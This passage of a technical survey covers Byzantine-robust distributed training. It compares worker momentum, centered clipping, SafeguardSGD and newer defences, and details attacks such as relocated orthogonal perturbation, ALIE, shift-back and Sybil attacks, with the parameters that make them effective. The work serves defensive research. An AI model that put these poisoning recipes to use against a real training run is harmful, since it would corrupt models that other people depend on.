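The theorems for the two families differ in what they assume and in what they guarantee:

| | Worker momentum with a robust rule | SafeguardSGD |
|---|---|---|
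| Honest noise | Variance at most σ² | Length at most V |
| Steps to reach a gradient of length ε, without constants | (1/n + δ)σ²/ε⁴ | (1/n + δ²)V²/ε⁴ |
| Guaranteed result | Stationary point | Local minimum, with d times as many steps |
| Treatment of suspects | Limited influence | Removal |
| Storage | One vector per worker, kept by the worker | Two vectors per worker, kept by the server |

The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues assumes bounded noise. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and point out that it excludes even normally distributed noise. However, Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if long noise vectors are as rare as under a normal distribution. The theory does not cover noise with heavier tails, which Karimireddy and colleagues expect in deep learning.

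The noise assumption also accounts for part of the difference between δ² and δ (a factor of 1.5 instead of six for 5 Byzantine workers out of 50), because V can be much larger than σ. In the honest-spikes problem from the lower bound for rules without memory, a spike is about σ/√p long, with p = δ/6. Then δ²V² is about 6δσ², and the two rates have the same order. So δ² gives a better rate only when the largest noise is not much larger than the typical noise.

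SafeguardSGD's guarantee of reaching a local minimum is stronger than a guarantee of reaching a stationary point, which is any point where the gradient is zero, including saddle points. In theory, the number of steps needed to reach a local minimum grows with the number of parameters d. To reach a stationary point, SafeguardSGD needs only one window and no added noise, and the number of steps has no factor of d.

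Expelling an honest worker does more harm than discounting it for a while, because the server loses that worker's data and the Byzantine share of the remaining workers goes up. SafeguardSGD's theorem shows that such mistakes are unlikely, but it assumes iid data and a correct value of V. If an honest worker held data from a different distribution, its sum would drift in proportion to T, as an attacker's does. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal a high-risk decision and add that periodic resets make the method sensitive to the window length.

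Argyrou and colleagues used SafeguardSGD in their fire-detection experiments with iid data. In one version, the workers still on the trusted list took turns as the server. Without an attack, each of the five workers led 20 of the 100 rounds, so the method expelled no one by mistake. Catching attackers made little difference to accuracy, though. When one worker sent half its true gradient, balanced accuracy was 95.5% with SafeguardSGD, 95.4% with Krum and 95.3% with centered clipping.

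The server must also choose thresholds without knowing V. The main text of the SafeguardSGD paper says this requires a trial run on an honest worker, which is difficult if the server cannot tell who is honest. Its appendix describes a rule that needs no trial run. The server measures how far the reference worker is from its nearer neighbours, a little over half of all workers, and removes any worker more than 1.5 times that distance from the reference worker. A minimum distance of 5, based on the size of the gradients at the start of training, prevents removals while the sums are still small. An earlier version used a trial run of 20 passes. Karimireddy and colleagues complained that the thresholds needed separate tuning for each attack, but this seems to apply to the earlier version, since the final one used the same rule throughout.

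They also found a more practical flaw in SafeguardSGD. It removes a worker only after using its latest gradient, so every Byzantine worker can get one message of any size into the average. In their test, four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸, either at the first step or at step 2,000. The model never recovered, while centered clipping withstood the same attack. SafeguardSGD's proof excludes this case by assuming that no message is very far from the true gradient. Checking the current gradient, as the 2018 method does, would prevent the attack, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention adding this check.

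### Newer detection and reputation methods

The SafeguardSGD experiments are still the clearest test of this approach under ALIE with iid data. Most newer methods come from federated learning, where workers usually hold differently distributed data, and are tested in that setting.

*FLARE* (2025) gives each worker a reputation based on how its updates affect accuracy, how unusual they look and how its behaviour changes over time. Its tests included ALIE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, all with unevenly distributed data. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) estimates each worker's reliability from the geometry of the updates and their effect on the model. In its CIFAR-10 test, the estimates for ALIE attackers separated from those for honest workers after two rounds. The attackers' estimates were close to zero by round seven,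 while those for honest workers settled between 0.4 and 0.5. Both methods judge updates partly by how well the resulting model performs. This can expose a harmful shift that looks statistically normal, but it requires suitable data to test on.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses long-term reputations in a network without a fixed server. When 20% of the workers were Byzantine, it reached 67.3% under ALIE, compared with 58.4% for Krum. Krum is a weak baseline for this attack, so the nine-point gain does not show how much the reputations contributed.

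A method that tracks workers over time can also test for the wrong pattern. *STAR-FL* (2026) compares each worker's update with a running average of that worker's past updates and treats low similarity as suspicious. This is well suited to detecting attackers who strike only occasionally. But ALIE's updates are steadier than honest ones, because they contain less noise and their shift barely changes direction, so the attackers could appear more reliable than honest workers. *STAR-FL* might still catch them, since it sorts workers into two clusters by similarity and flags the smaller one.

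*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger of expelling honest machines. Its method trains robustly for a while, tests every machine once, cuts off the suspects and continues with ordinary SGD. In the test, each machine computes gradients on two separate halves of a reserved dataset. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of honest machines among those it cuts off. It doesn't assume a particular noise distribution, but it requires honest machines to have iid data. The attack model is narrow because it treats Byzantine machines as having data from a different distribution. A machine that behaved honestly during the test and attacked afterwards would not be checked again.

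In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) apply running averages to a different form of distributed training, in which each machine holds only some of a model's layers. Trusted verifiers between the machines compare the signals passing through with a running average over all workers at that stage. A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one, and its violation count drops by one after 100 clean steps in a row. They used this system to train language models of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 176 workers, some of them malicious.

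Their tests include an attack inspired by ALIE that replaces the fixed shift with fresh random noise of a similar size at every step. This noise largely cancels over time, so the test omits the steady shift that makes ALIE dangerous. The violation counter might miss a steady shift, because a worker that stays just below the threshold at every step never adds to its count.

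## Attacks designed against defences with memory

An attacker who knows what a server stores from earlier rounds can exploit it. The attack fitted to SafeguardSGD's thresholds used the server's records of its workers. Centered clipping is an easier target because it stores the server's previous output, which every worker can calculate. In 2022, Özfatura and colleagues built an attack on this weakness that did far more damage to centered clipping than ALIE or IPM, even with iid data and worker momentum.

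### A reference point in plain view

Centered clipping limits how far each message can lie from the previous output v_{t−1}. The server has just moved the model by −η times that output, so a worker that keeps the last two models can recover it:

$$v_{t-1} = \frac{x_{t-1} - x_t}{\eta}$$

The attacker only has to know or guess the learning rate η.

ALIE and IPM ignore the server's previous output v_{t−1}. They build their messages from the honest workers' current mean m̄_t, which usually lies some distance from v_{t−1}. Özfatura and colleagues argue that centered clipping does well against both attacks largely because of this mismatch. Suppose the clipping radius τ is 1 and the honest mean is 0.8 from v_{t−1}. An attacker that adds a sideways shift of length 1 to the honest mean sends a message 1.28 from v_{t−1}. The server shortens that difference to 1, which leaves a sideways shift of 0.78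 and a move of 0.62 towards the honest mean. If the attacker adds the same shift to v_{t−1} instead, the message lies exactly at the radius, so the server accepts the whole shift and the message contributes nothing towards the honest mean.

Clipping also shortens a message's difference from the reference without changing its direction, so a sideways push stays sideways. Whatever gets through becomes part of the next reference point, and the attacker can start from there at the next step.

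### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

The attack that Özfatura and colleagues built on these weaknesses is called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). Every Byzantine worker sends

$$a\,v_{t-1} + (1-a)\,\bar m_t + z\,\Delta_t$$

where Δ_t has length 1. The weight a sets the location of the message, from the honest mean (a = 0) to the previous output (a = 1), and z sets the size of the shift.

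To find the direction, the attacker takes a mixture of the previous output and the honest mean, r_t = b v_{t−1} + (1 − b) m̄_t. It then takes the vector whose coordinates are all 1 and removes the part that points along r_t. The remainder p_t is perpendicular to r_t, and the angle θ determines how the two combine:

$$\Delta_t = \cos\theta\,\frac{r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert} + \sin\theta\,\frac{p_t}{\lVert p_t\rVert}$$

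The default settings are a = 1, b = 0.9, θ = 90° and z = 1. The vector of ones never changes, so the shift is nearly the same at every step unless r_t points in much the same direction as that vector. In a model with a million parameters, the shift changes each coordinate by about 0.001.

In a search over these settings on CIFAR-10, with β = 0.9 and τ = 1, moving the message from the honest mean to the previous output lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 46.2%. Pointing straight backwards (θ = 180°) was much less effective, with accuracy at 68.3%, while 120° was slightly more effective than the default, at 40.4%. Setting b = 1 lowered accuracy to 40.1%. With a = b = 1, the attacker uses only the models that the server sends out, so it doesn't have to be omniscient. Values of z from 1 to 100 worked about equally well against centered clipping, which cuts the resulting perturbations to the same length.

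### Results on iid data

Özfatura and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100. The main experiments had 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and ran for 100 epochs. At each step, each worker used 32 images and the server made one clipping pass. Each cell below gives test accuracy at β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99.

| Data and defence | ROP | ALIE | IPM |
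|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 68.5 / 85.0 / 85.2 | 60.1 / 89.4 / 89.2 | 84.3 / 88.3 / 88.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, centered clipping, τ = 1 | 70.6 / 79.3 / 83.8 | 84.8 / 90.6 / 90.7 | 88.7 / 90.5 / 90.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, geometric median | 82.9 / 83.5 / 86.8 | 10.0 / 87.4 / 90.1 | 80.9 / 86.6 / 88.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 84.4 / 86.2 / 87.2 | 10.0 / 90.1 / 90.7 | 88.9 / 90.3 / 90.1 |
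| CIFAR-10, centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 20.3 / 39.8 / 64.8 | 40.7 / 72.2 / 80.1 | 64.9 / 72.0 / 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, centered clipping, τ = 1 | 22.8 / 46.2 / 48.9 | 36.9 / 80.1 / 84.6 | 68.3 / 86.3 / 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10, geometric median | 37.8 / 43.3 / 52.6 | 31.9 / 32.3 / 72.3 | 58.6 / 66.4 / 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 60.7 / 61.9 / 65.9 | 49.6 / 71.8 / 82.9 | 85.0 / 85.4 / 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100, centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 1.0 / 23.2 / 33.4 | 11.8 / 47.5 / 49.4 | 10.1 / 46.6 / 44.8 |
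| CIFAR-100, centered clipping, τ = 1 | 6.4 / 10.7 / 19.2 | 16.3 / 45.9 / 59.0 | 32.0 / 60.2 / 61.0 |
| CIFAR-100, geometric median | 9.0 / 14.6 / 21.2 | 9.1 / 17.8 / 23.1 | 6.1 / 18.8 / 29.2 |
| CIFAR-100, trimmed mean | 18.1 / 32.5 / 35.2 | 26.8 / 26.5 / 54.8 | 54.0 / 60.6 / 58.9 |

Whenever the workers used momentum, ROP did more damage to centered clipping than ALIE or IPM did. Results against the other two rules were mixed. For instance, without momentum, ALIE did more damage to trimmed mean than ROP did on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100.

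ROP also needed few workers. The next table is for CIFAR-10 with β = 0.99 and τ = 1.

| Byzantine workers out of 25 | ROP | ALIE | IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 86.4 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| 5 | 48.9 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| 7 | 45.8 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| 8 | 40.3 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 32.1 | 56.7 | 83.1 |
| 12 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 82.4 |

The comparison with ALIE is somewhat unfair because ALIE used the strength given by the corrected 2019 formula, which is only z = 0.25 when 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) later varied that strength against centered clipping with β = 0.9 and τ = 1. Accuracy was 82% at z = 0.25, 66% at z = 0.5 and 50% at z = 1. At z = 1, ALIE's messages were on average 1.2 from the reference, so the server was already clipping them, but they still did almost as much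 harm as ROP. Much of ROP's advantage in the tables therefore comes from its larger shift, although the search over settings shows that location matters too.

ROP is also a specialised attack. In the 2024 experiments it had little effect on Multi-Krum, which reached 88.2% under ROP and 89.2% without an attack. ROP's messages lie far enough from the honest ones for Multi-Krum to discard them.

### When honest updates look more unusual

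Özfatura and colleagues found that checking whether each message points in roughly the same direction as the server's last update would favour ROP, because its malicious message was better aligned with that update than the honest mean was. With τ = 1, the cosine similarity to the previous update was between −0.03 and 0.07 for the honest mean, depending on β, and between 0.27 and 0.48 for the malicious message. With τ = 0.1, the ranges were 0 to 0.3 and 0.75 to 0.94, respectively.

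The malicious message scores well because it consists of the previous update plus a perpendicular shift, so its similarity to that update is always positive. The honest mean scores lower because it contains new noise and lacks the earlier malicious shifts present in the reference. The attack had already moved the reference in the measured runs, so these measurements don't show that honest updates would look unusual in a run without an attack.

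A defence that records each worker's messages should still detect ROP's nearly constant push, but neither of the two papers tested such a defence.

### Sequential centered clipping

Özfatura and colleagues proposed a fix, sequential centered clipping, to make the reference harder to predict. The server sorts workers by the cosine similarity between their messages and the previous output, then divides the sorted list into clusters. It forms groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster. With 25 workers and three clusters, this gives nine groups. The server averages the first group's messages and clips that average around the previous output. The result becomes the reference for the second group, and so on.

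An attacker can still calculate the first reference, but the later ones depend on the random draw. The sorting also separates Byzantine workers that send identical messages, because their similarities are identical and they tend to fall into the same cluster and end up in different groups. The server then averages each malicious message with two others before clipping. The method works less well against ALIE, whose messages can be spread over several clusters when the honest workers' noise is large, so Özfatura and colleagues recommend combining the method with momentum at β = 0.9.

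On CIFAR-10, sequential clipping raised accuracy under every attack tested, and with β = 0.9 accuracy came close to its level without an attack. A variant that clips twice recovered fully from ROP at every β, but did no better than ordinary centered clipping against the other attacks.

These tests used the version of ROP designed for ordinary centered clipping. An attacker that knew about the sorting could vary its messages' similarities so that they spread over the clusters. The printed algorithm also lets a group's average replace the reference completely if it lies within the radius, so the final output could be the average of the last group alone. The experiments apparently averaged over groups, which would avoid this problem.

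### Why the convergence theorem still holds

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum with a suitable aggregation rule can make the average squared gradient as small as desired, and ROP seems to contradict this. A rough calculation shows why it doesn't. Let N be the typical length of the noise in an honest message. Honest messages lie about N from the reference, so the server multiplies their differences from it by s = min(1, τ/N). If the Byzantine workers always push a distance τ in a fixed direction u, one clipping pass gives

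$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\delta)\,s\,(\bar m - v_{t-1}) + \delta\tau u$$

This settles at a constant distance from the honest mean:

$$v - \bar m = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\max(\tau, N)\,u$$

The lasting shift is therefore proportional to the larger of the radius and the noise. A very small radius doesn't help because it also restricts the honest workers.

In the 2024 experiments with β = 0.9, increasing ALIE's z by 1 increased the distance between its message and the reference by about 1, so N is about 1. The formula for momentum then gives an N of about 4.4 at β = 0 and 0.3 at β = 0.99. The table compares the estimated shift with the accuracy under ROP on CIFAR-10.

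| β | Noise N | Shift, τ = 0.1 | Accuracy, τ = 0.1 | Shift, τ = 1 | Accuracy, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 22.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 39.8 | 0.25 | 46.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 64.8 | 0.25 | 48.9 |

Momentum substantially weakens ROP only if the radius τ shrinks with the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues multiplied the radius by 1 − β in their experiments, whereas Özfatura and colleagues used the same two radii throughout. Going from β = 0.9 and τ = 1 to β = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, which follows Karimireddy and colleagues' rule, raises accuracy by 19 points, compared with only 3 points if τ stays at 1.

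The main experiments also exceeded the theorem's limit on Byzantine workers. The proof for centered clipping covers at most 10%, and these tests had 20%. This cannot be the whole explanation, since ROP still caused a drop of about 7 points with two Byzantine workers out of 25 (8%), and trimmed mean has guarantees at 20%.

For a single clipping pass, the proof also requires the reference point to be independent of the honest messages and its expected squared distance from their mean to be at most ρ², the bound on the squared distance between two honest messages. The previous output may meet neither condition, because it contains some of the same past gradients as the honest averages and ROP is designed to push it away from them. For an arbitrary starting point, the proof uses hundreds of passes on a random two thirds of the workers and a final pass on the rest. Karimireddy and colleagues call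 this split a technicality and expect the simpler method to have similar guarantees, but they did not prove it.

The prescribed radius also differs from those used in the experiments. With 10% Byzantine workers and a good reference, the formula in the proof gives a radius of about 10ρ, or roughly 15 at β = 0.9, far above the 0.1 and 1 that Özfatura and colleagues used. A radius of 15 would constrain ROP less, and the theorem would still hold. Its constant of 4000 allows a squared error of 400ρ², so the server's output can be 20ρ from the honest mean.

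The theorem ties momentum to the learning rate, so β approaches one in longer runs and the error vanishes. The experiments kept β fixed, even when the learning rate fell to a tenth of its value after 75 passes. With a fixed β, the proof's bound contains the term 10cδ(1 − β)σ², which does not shrink with longer training, so the theory allows a lasting error.

The runs also lasted only 6,250 steps, far too few for the guarantee to be useful. With two Byzantine workers out of 25 and c = 4000, the theorem's bound on the average squared gradient is still more than 100σ² after that many steps. It would take about 80 million steps to fall to σ².

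Even for an unlimited run, the theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which can also occur at a saddle point. Özfatura and colleagues believe that ROP drives models to saddle points, which would be compatible with the theorem. Their evidence is the training loss, which cannot settle the question by itself.

### Attacks and repairs since 2024

None of the later attacks considered here breaks a momentum-based defence within its stated assumptions. The hybrid sparse attack from *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* comes closest. It applies ALIE's small shift to most parameters and a larger shift of 1.5 standard deviations to a few of the most important ones. The attacker finds these with a pruning method, which normally identifies the weights whose removal would harm the network most.

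With iid CIFAR-10 data, β = 0.9 and 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, this attack reduced centered clipping to 33.9% accuracy, compared with 47.4% under ROP and 87.4% without an attack. Multi-Krum, which had withstood ROP, fell to 16.3%. A version that adjusts the smaller shift at every step held all eight defences in the comparison to at most 54.4% accuracy. The theory for trimmed mean covers a 20% Byzantine share, but it allows a lasting error here because β was again fixed.

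Other attacks openly violate an assumption. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* gives an example in which three workers use momentum and the attacker controls only one at a time, adding the same vector to that worker's gradient. By moving from worker to worker, the attacker leaves part of that vector in all three running averages, so no honest majority remains. The error levelled off above the optimum at every momentum value tested, with both the mean and the coordinate-wise median. When the attacker stayed with one worker, a stronger attack did not produce a clearly larger final error.

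Sampling can also give the attacker a temporary majority. If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine and the server picks five at random for each step, at least three of those five will be Byzantine about once every 27 steps. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) exploits this with a "shift-back" attack, in which the Byzantine workers, whenever they hold a majority, send the vector that leads back to the initial model. None of the aggregation rules tested with worker momentum withstood the attack without clipping. Clipping, which limits how much a bad step can undo, restored convergence. According to the thesis, however, other attacks could harm a method with clipping more than one without it.

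However, *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves that clipping every gradient to a constant length before aggregation breaks the standard robustness guarantee. Suppose all honest workers send the same vector of length 5 and the server clips at 2. Under the guarantee, the server must return the honest workers' exact mean because they agree perfectly, but it can't, since every clipped vector has length at most 2. The paper restores the guarantee by replacing the constant with an adaptive threshold.

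An attacker can also evade a defence with memory by disconnecting and rejoining. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes malicious workers that reconnect and try a new strategy. If the server treats them as new workers, its records of their earlier behaviour are useless. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants before training, which works only if the server can verify who they are.

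## Conditions the guarantees need

The convergence theorems for worker momentum and SafeguardSGD assume that the same workers stay Byzantine for long periods and that every worker reports at every step. The server also needs estimates of the gradient noise and often of the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. Any of these conditions can fail even when the data are iid. If they all hold, the theorems still guarantee only a small gradient of the honest workers' loss, and a model with a backdoor can also have a small gradient.

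### When the Byzantine set keeps changing

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of workers can be Byzantine at every step, their lower bound of order δσ²/μ applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. A server with memory can tell the honest-spikes problem from the fake-spikes problem as long as the fake spikes keep coming from the same workers. But if the attacker takes over a new random set of workers at each step, fake spikes come from random workers, just as honest spikes do, and the full record of who sent what has the same distribution in both problems.

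The bound assumes that each worker computes one noisy gradient per step. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* avoids it with a method called DynaBRO, in which workers compute several. Very large batches would also work, but the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of steps T, for a total of about T² gradients per worker. DynaBRO gets a similar benefit much more cheaply. At each step the server draws a random whole number J, which equals j with probability 2^(−j), and combines three robust aggregates:

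$$g = \hat g^{\,0} + 2^{J}\big(\hat g^{\,J} - \hat g^{\,J-1}\big)$$

Here ĝ^j is the aggregate when every worker averages 2^j gradients. The factor 2^J cancels the probability of drawing J, so in expectation the intermediate aggregates cancel, leaving only the aggregate for the largest batch. With T = 10,000, the largest batch has 8,192 gradients, but a worker computes only about 20 per step on average. However, the server's gradient is noisier, with a variance that grows like log T.

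The cancellation works only if the attack affects a batch of a given size in the same way whether that batch is the larger or the smaller of the pair. An attacker that knew J could push the two aggregates in opposite directions and leave a bias that does not shrink with T. The server can prevent this by requesting gradients one at a time without revealing when it will stop.

If workers change sides only between steps, the changes cost DynaBRO nothing. A change partway through a step is more dangerous, because a few bad gradients can spoil a worker's average for the larger batch. The server therefore checks whether ĝ^J and ĝ^(J−1) are suspiciously far apart, and if so uses only ĝ⁰. Let T_d be the number of steps with a change inside them, and let V again be the maximum length of the noise. With a good aggregation rule, and without logarithms and constants, the guarantee is

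$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(x_t)\rVert^2 \lesssim V\sqrt{\frac{\delta+1/n}{T}} + V^2\Big(\delta+\frac1n\Big)\frac{T_d}{T}$$

About √T such steps in a run of T steps, or 1,000 in a run of a million, leave the convergence rate unchanged. If such steps make up a fixed share of the run, some error remains no matter how long training lasts.

A similar number of changes defeats worker momentum. The three-worker attack described earlier switches targets every 1/(3(1 − β)) steps, about every 33 steps at β = 0.99. After the first cycle, every worker's average contains at least 48% of the attacker's vector, which can be arbitrarily large. The momentum theorem sets 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T, so the attack needs only on the order of √T switches.

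The experiments show the same dependence on memory length. In one, 8 of 17 workers training a model on MNIST reversed their gradients, and the attacker drew a new set of eight every K steps. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while β = 0.9 did well at K = 20. DynaBRO was stable at K = 5 with the same total number of gradient computations.

In a CIFAR-10 test under the IPM attack, each of 25 workers turned Byzantine at random for a fixed number of steps. Momentum with β = 0.9 slightly outperformed DynaBRO when roughly 9% of workers were Byzantine at a time, but DynaBRO did much better when the share averaged about a third and sometimes exceeded half. These runs left out the distance check, so they do not test the full method.

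*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah et al., 2026) also lets the Byzantine set vary from step to step. Workers compute exact gradients on overlapping parts of the training set, so honest messages become more alike as the overlap grows. This reduces the variation an attacker can hide in, and it requires no record of past steps.

### Fake identities

If anyone can join under any name, one attacker can pose as many workers (a Sybil attack). With 40 honest workers, an attacker using 40 accounts on one computer sends half of all messages, and no aggregation rule can then guarantee a good result.

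The registration Karimireddy and colleagues suggest, with verified identities, would prevent both this and rejoining under a new name. It would not prevent an attacker from breaking into a registered honest machine during training. The outcome then depends on how quickly the attacker can move between machines compared with the length of the server's or the workers' memory.

### When only some workers take part

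In federated learning, the server usually samples a few workers for each step. This weakens momentum because a worker that takes part in one step in ten needs about 1,000 steps to collect 100 gradients, and the oldest were computed on a very different model. If the server samples 20 of 1,000 workers for 500 steps, each worker contributes only ten times on average.

The sample can also contain too many Byzantine workers. Suppose 5 of 20 workers are Byzantine and the server picks four at random. There are 4,845 possible samples. In 155 of them, at least three of the four workers are Byzantine, and in another 1,050 exactly two are:

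$$\frac{155}{4845} \approx 3.2\%, \qquad \frac{155+1050}{4845} \approx 24.9\%$$

Honest workers therefore have no majority at one step in four. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one outright Byzantine majority is about 96%. A single such step can ruin the model, because the attacker can then control the output of an ordinary robust aggregation rule.

One solution is to sample more workers. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived how many the server needs to keep Byzantine workers in the minority at every step with probability P:

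$$\hat n \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(4T/(1-P)\big)}{D(\tfrac12,\delta)} + 2, \qquad D(\tfrac12,\delta) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2\delta} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}$$

They also give a larger sample size at which Byzantine workers cause error of the same order as with full participation. The table applies both formulas to a run of 500 steps with P = 99%.

| Byzantine share δ | Sample for an honest majority throughout | Sample for near-optimal error |
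|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | about 600 | about 1,200 |

These numbers do not depend on the total number of workers, so sampling can save a lot of computation in a network of thousands. If a formula gives more workers than exist, the server has to use them all. The second column is larger at 10% than at 20% because the target error is smaller when fewer workers are Byzantine.

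At the minimum sample size, the aggregation rule has to prepare for a much larger attack than the average one. With 10% of workers Byzantine, a sample of 26 contains two or three on average, but the rule must tolerate 11. The formula is also somewhat cautious. In a test with 30 Byzantine workers out of 150, training failed with samples below 30, while the formula asks for 57. (The data in that test were not iid.)

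Larger samples do not stop a time-coordinated attack. Allouah and colleagues analysed a method without momentum in which each worker takes K SGD steps before reporting. On iid data, its guarantee leaves a lasting error proportional to σ²/K. More local steps reduce the noise much as a larger batch does. In their experiments, increasing K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. They describe removing the remaining σ² error in the federated setting as an open problem.

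### Clipping gradient differences

A server can also limit what a Byzantine majority can do in one step by clipping messages. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues adapted Byz-VR-MARINA in this way in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023). In Byz-VR-MARINA, honest workers usually send the last aggregate plus a gradient difference. If gradients change by at most L times the distance the model moves, no honest difference is longer than L‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖. The server clips each difference at twice that length. Without compression, this leaves honest messages unchanged, and even a sample of only Byzantine workers can change the aggregate only by an amount proportional to the model's last move.

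The method needs an honest majority in some steps. With a small probability p, a step uses a larger sample of workers, each of which computes an exact gradient on all its data. That sample must be large enough for the aggregation rule to tolerate every Byzantine worker in the network being in it. With 5 Byzantine workers and a rule that tolerates just under half, it needs at least 11 workers. The other steps can use a single worker, even if that worker is Byzantine.

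Malinovsky and colleagues proved that the expected squared gradient falls like 1/T, with no lasting error on iid data. However, the largest learning rate the theorem allows shrinks roughly in proportion to p. They tested the method on a simple classifier, using the same numbers as in the probability example and giving every worker the full dataset. Under the shift-back attack, the method converged to the exact solution, while without clipping the model stayed at its starting point.

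For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues replaced variance reduction with worker momentum and clipped the difference between each message and the last aggregate. This version worked in their experiments but has no convergence proof.

### Reusing old momentum

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, proposed a method with both momentum and a convergence proof. The server stores every worker's latest momentum and aggregates all n vectors at each step, including those of absent workers. Byzantine workers therefore make up the same minority at every step, whatever the sample. If the server samples each worker with probability p, the stored vector follows

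$$m_{i,t} = (1-\alpha p)\,m_{i,t-1} + \begin{cases} \alpha\, g_{i,t} & \text{if worker } i \text{ takes part} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where α corresponds to 1 − β. Shrinking every vector by the same factor avoids extra variance from the random gaps between a worker's contributions.

On iid data, the leading term of the guarantee is the same as for worker momentum, with T replaced by pT. At p = 0.1, training takes ten times as many steps but computes a tenth as many gradients per step, so the total computation is about the same. The server must store one vector per worker, which can take a lot of memory in a large network.

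The theorem also limits the Byzantine share to δ < 1/(60cα(1 − p)) for iid data, where c is the constant of the aggregation rule. With c = 10, α = 1 and p = 0.1, fewer than one worker in 540 may be Byzantine. Otsuka and colleagues call such a limit mild, but most of the attacks discussed so far would exceed it. The limit loosens in long runs, where the theorem makes α small. With the same c and p, tolerating a 20% share requires α below about 0.009.

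The experiments by Otsuka and colleagues went well beyond the conditions their theory covers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and sampled each worker with probability 0.1, so sampled Byzantine workers outnumber sampled honest ones at about one step in 13. With centered clipping, methods that aggregated only the sampled workers' messages collapsed within the first pass over the data, with or without momentum. The new method stayed stable and usually had the highest final accuracy under five attacks, including ALIE and IPM, on both iid and non-iid data. The new method did poorly with some other aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues left attacks designed specifically against the stored momentum to future work.

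A server with a small trusted dataset does not have to rely on an honest majority. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a dataset to compute a reference direction and pulls each worker's update towards it. Its convergence proof covers partial participation and relaxes the usual limit on the share of attackers.

### Guessing δ and σ

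Trimmed mean shows why underestimating the Byzantine share is worse than overestimating it. Suppose 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine but the server drops only 10 values at each end. Two Byzantine values can remain in the average, and the attacker can make them arbitrarily large. If the server instead drops 25 at each end, it computes the median. With normal noise and no attack, this raises the variance by about 57% compared with the mean, so training still works but is slower.

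The learning rate is less sensitive to a wrong guess of the Byzantine fraction δ. For a long run with worker momentum, the main part of the bound has the form A/η + Bη, where B is proportional to σ²(1/n + δ), ignoring constants. A learning rate r times the best one multiplies this part by (r + 1/r)/2. If 40% of 50 workers are Byzantine but the server assumes 10%, it sets the learning rate 1.9 times too high, which raises this part of the bound by only about 20%. The aggregation rule still has to tolerate the true 40%.

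Any guarantee needs some limit on the noise. Choudhary and colleagues note that without an upper bound on the honest variance, a small number of corrupted messages can make the honest mean impossible to recover. In the spike example, the possible error grows with the size of the spike, so it is unbounded if spikes can be arbitrarily large.

The effect of a wrong noise estimate depends on how the server uses it. In one version of DynaBRO, the server looks for a message close to more than half of all messages, then averages the messages whose distance from it is within a threshold proportional to V. If the server's estimate of V is far too low, it finds no such message and returns zero, so training stops. If the estimate is twice the true value, Byzantine workers can shift the average twice as far. When the attack is the main source of error, offsetting this larger shift takes about four times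 as many steps. Centered clipping has a similar problem when its radius is too large, as the results under ROP showed.

When combined with bucketing, Krum and both kinds of median need an upper limit on δ but no estimate of ρ, the spread of honest messages. Malinovsky and colleagues rely on such rules because this spread changes during training.

The version of DynaBRO with a threshold needs V but not δ, because it sets the learning rate from the lengths of past updates. Its guarantee then tolerates fewer steps in which a worker changes sides partway through. In 2024, *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* reported no known optimal aggregation rule that needs neither the noise level nor the Byzantine share.

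### Why convergence does not rule out a backdoor

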